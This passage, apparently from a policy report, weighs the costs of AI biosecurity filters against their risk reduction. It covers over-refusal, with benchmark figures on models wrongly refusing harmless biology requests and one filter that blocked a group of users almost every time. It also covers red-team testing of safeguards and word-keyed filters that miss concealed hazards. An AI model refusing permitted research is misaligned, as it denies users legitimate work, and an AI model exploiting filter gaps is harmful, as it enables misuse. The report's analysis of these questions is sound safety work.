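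The fourth row of the table shows the effect. Suppose the 1.35 million requests that B flags come from researchers who each lose £10, and the other 7.65 million that A flags come from people who each lose 59p. Users still lose about £18 million under A, an average of £2 per request, but under B they lose £13.5 million instead of £2.7 million. B now saves only £4.5 million over A, so the case for the narrower filter is much weaker than it looks from the fall in fallbacks. The case for vetted access is much stronger, because C restores 850,000 requests worth £10 each. C could add up to 75 in a million to the yearly risk and still be worth having.

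The £2 figure leaves out patients who are affected by the filter but never sent a request, and counting them can change the result further. Suppose the filter delays by one month a medicine that would save 100 lives a year. About 8 more people would die, a loss of about £11 million on HSE's figure. Researchers get the weaker model under both A and B, so the delay would not affect the choice between them. But if verified access prevented the delay, C's advantage over B in the original case would grow from £0.7 million to nearly £12 million.

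C's advantage is the least secure result in the original case. Vetting costs £1 million and restores 850,000 requests, so it is worthwhile only if a weaker answer costs at least £1.18. A chart in the EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) could display this sort of weakness. It gives a weight a red bar if a change of less than 5 points out of 100 would reverse the result, and a green bar if that would take a change of more than 15. In the developer's version, the assumed £2 cost of a weaker answer would need a warning next to C, even though B's advantage over A might survive much larger changes.

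### What a weaker answer really costs

The loss per request is the easiest of the uncertain numbers to improve, because the assessor can measure it. The assessor would take a random sample of flagged requests, run each through both models with the filter off, and ask specialists to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote which. The specialists would also estimate how long the user would need to repair the weaker answer. Only the developer can turn the filter off, so an outside assessor would need the developer's cooperation.

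Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute for measuring the lost capability directly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 completed 52.6%, Opus 5 29.0% and Fable 5 24.7%. The margin of error is large enough that Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be equally good. By these scores, a user whose request fell back to Opus 5 lost a lot compared with Fable 5.1 and nothing compared with Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the tests with its safeguards on, and Opus 5 handled the biology tasks that the safeguards flagged, so the scores probably understate what the Fable models could have done.

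### Who gets the false positives

A safeguard with an overall rate of 13.5% can still block one group almost every time, as Fable 5's did at launch. The assessor would therefore ask for separate rates for patients, students, clinicians, university researchers and drug companies.

The share of requests that a model refuses is also a bad guide to how well it tells dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 frontier models the same biology prompts, in matched sets of three that differed only in whether the request was harmless, borderline or dual-use. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. The paper measured discrimination with Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A filter that refuses everything scores zero, one that refuses 95% of dangerous requests and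 90% of harmless ones scores 0.05, and one that refuses 85% and 10% scores 0.75.

Grok 4.20 scored highest on discrimination, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use requests. A count of refusals would also not show that nine models often hedged on dual-use requests but helped anyway.

A broad filter may still miss dangerous requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out tasks. The models refused a significant share of routine research but missed many threats that the testers had concealed. Refusals depended largely on the words in a request, so a model might refuse a harmless task that used an alarming term and miss a hazard in a protein structure file. If A works mainly by reacting to more words, it may cut the risk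 far less than one would expect from its 90%.

Small samples can make a filter look better than it is. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for genome-editing plans that AI agents produce, refused none of 288 legitimate plans. By the rule of three, its true refusal rate could still be about 1%. The published upper bound is 1.03%, just above a 1% ceiling, which would mean about 103,000 wrongful refusals a year on 10 million requests. The plans also came from fixed templates, so the bound does not cover the varied ways real researchers phrase requests. But the bound was published with its limits, which makes it more informative than a bare claim of "no false positives" and would make it a good model for developers.

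### An outside estimate of the risk reduction

The developer should not be the only one to estimate how much risk A removes compared with B, because it may favor a loose filter to keep customers or a strict one to avoid blame. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that an outsider could adapt.

Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to make the model fulfil them, and the testers record how long each success takes. They add time for account bans, which they test separately. They combine the result with estimates of how long an attacker needs to succeed and how long attackers are willing to persist. The output is the difference between the risk with the model available and the risk without it.

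Clymer and colleagues use this to check whether risk stays below a set limit. An assessor could run it for filter A and for filter B, then subtract one result from the other. In an invented example, 20 people a year would try to misuse the model, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success if they got past the filter. If one in ten gets past B and one in twenty gets past A, the yearly risk is 2 in 10,000 with B and 1 in 10,000 with A. Testing the filters measures only the share of people who get past each one. The number of attackers and their chance of success have to come from judgement.

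Surveys of experts can provide a rough check. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

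The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is 85 in 10,000, more than 50 times the break-even figure for A. But that includes the effects of both the whole AI industry's safeguards and the screening of DNA orders. Suppose half of the fall comes from AI safeguards and one developer accounts for a fifth of that half. The developer's share is then 8.5 in 10,000. If B achieved 90% of that reduction and A achieved 95%, choosing A over B would cut the risk by about another 4 in 100,000. The two rules disagree in that range, so the developer would keep B under the net benefit rule and adopt A under ALARP. With a harm of £3.3 trillion, it would adopt A under both rules.

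The experts' forecasts call for caution because most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, a nearly 90-fold spread, for the yearly risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic once AI passes certain capability thresholds. The assessor should ask for the range as well as the middle estimate, and say whether the decision holds at both ends. In this case it would not, and the developer would have to admit that it was choosing a filter despite that uncertainty.

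### A date to look again

Any of these numbers could be wrong within months. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and its successor in September, so a review a year away would probably come after the model had been replaced. Three months would be more sensible, with an earlier review if the developer changes the filter or the fallback model, or if someone finds a new way past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release and have the developer respond before the estimated risk crosses its limit. They use one month as a placeholder for how long a fix might take.

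The developer should also write down in advance which results would change its decision. If the paired comparison put the cost of a weaker answer below £1.18, the developer would end vetted access or find a cheaper way to run it. If the outside estimate showed that verified users added more than 7 in a million to the yearly risk, the developer would tighten the checks. If A cut the risk by more than 1.53 in 10,000, the developer would go back to the broad block, even though millions of ordinary users would lose the better answers they had got used to.
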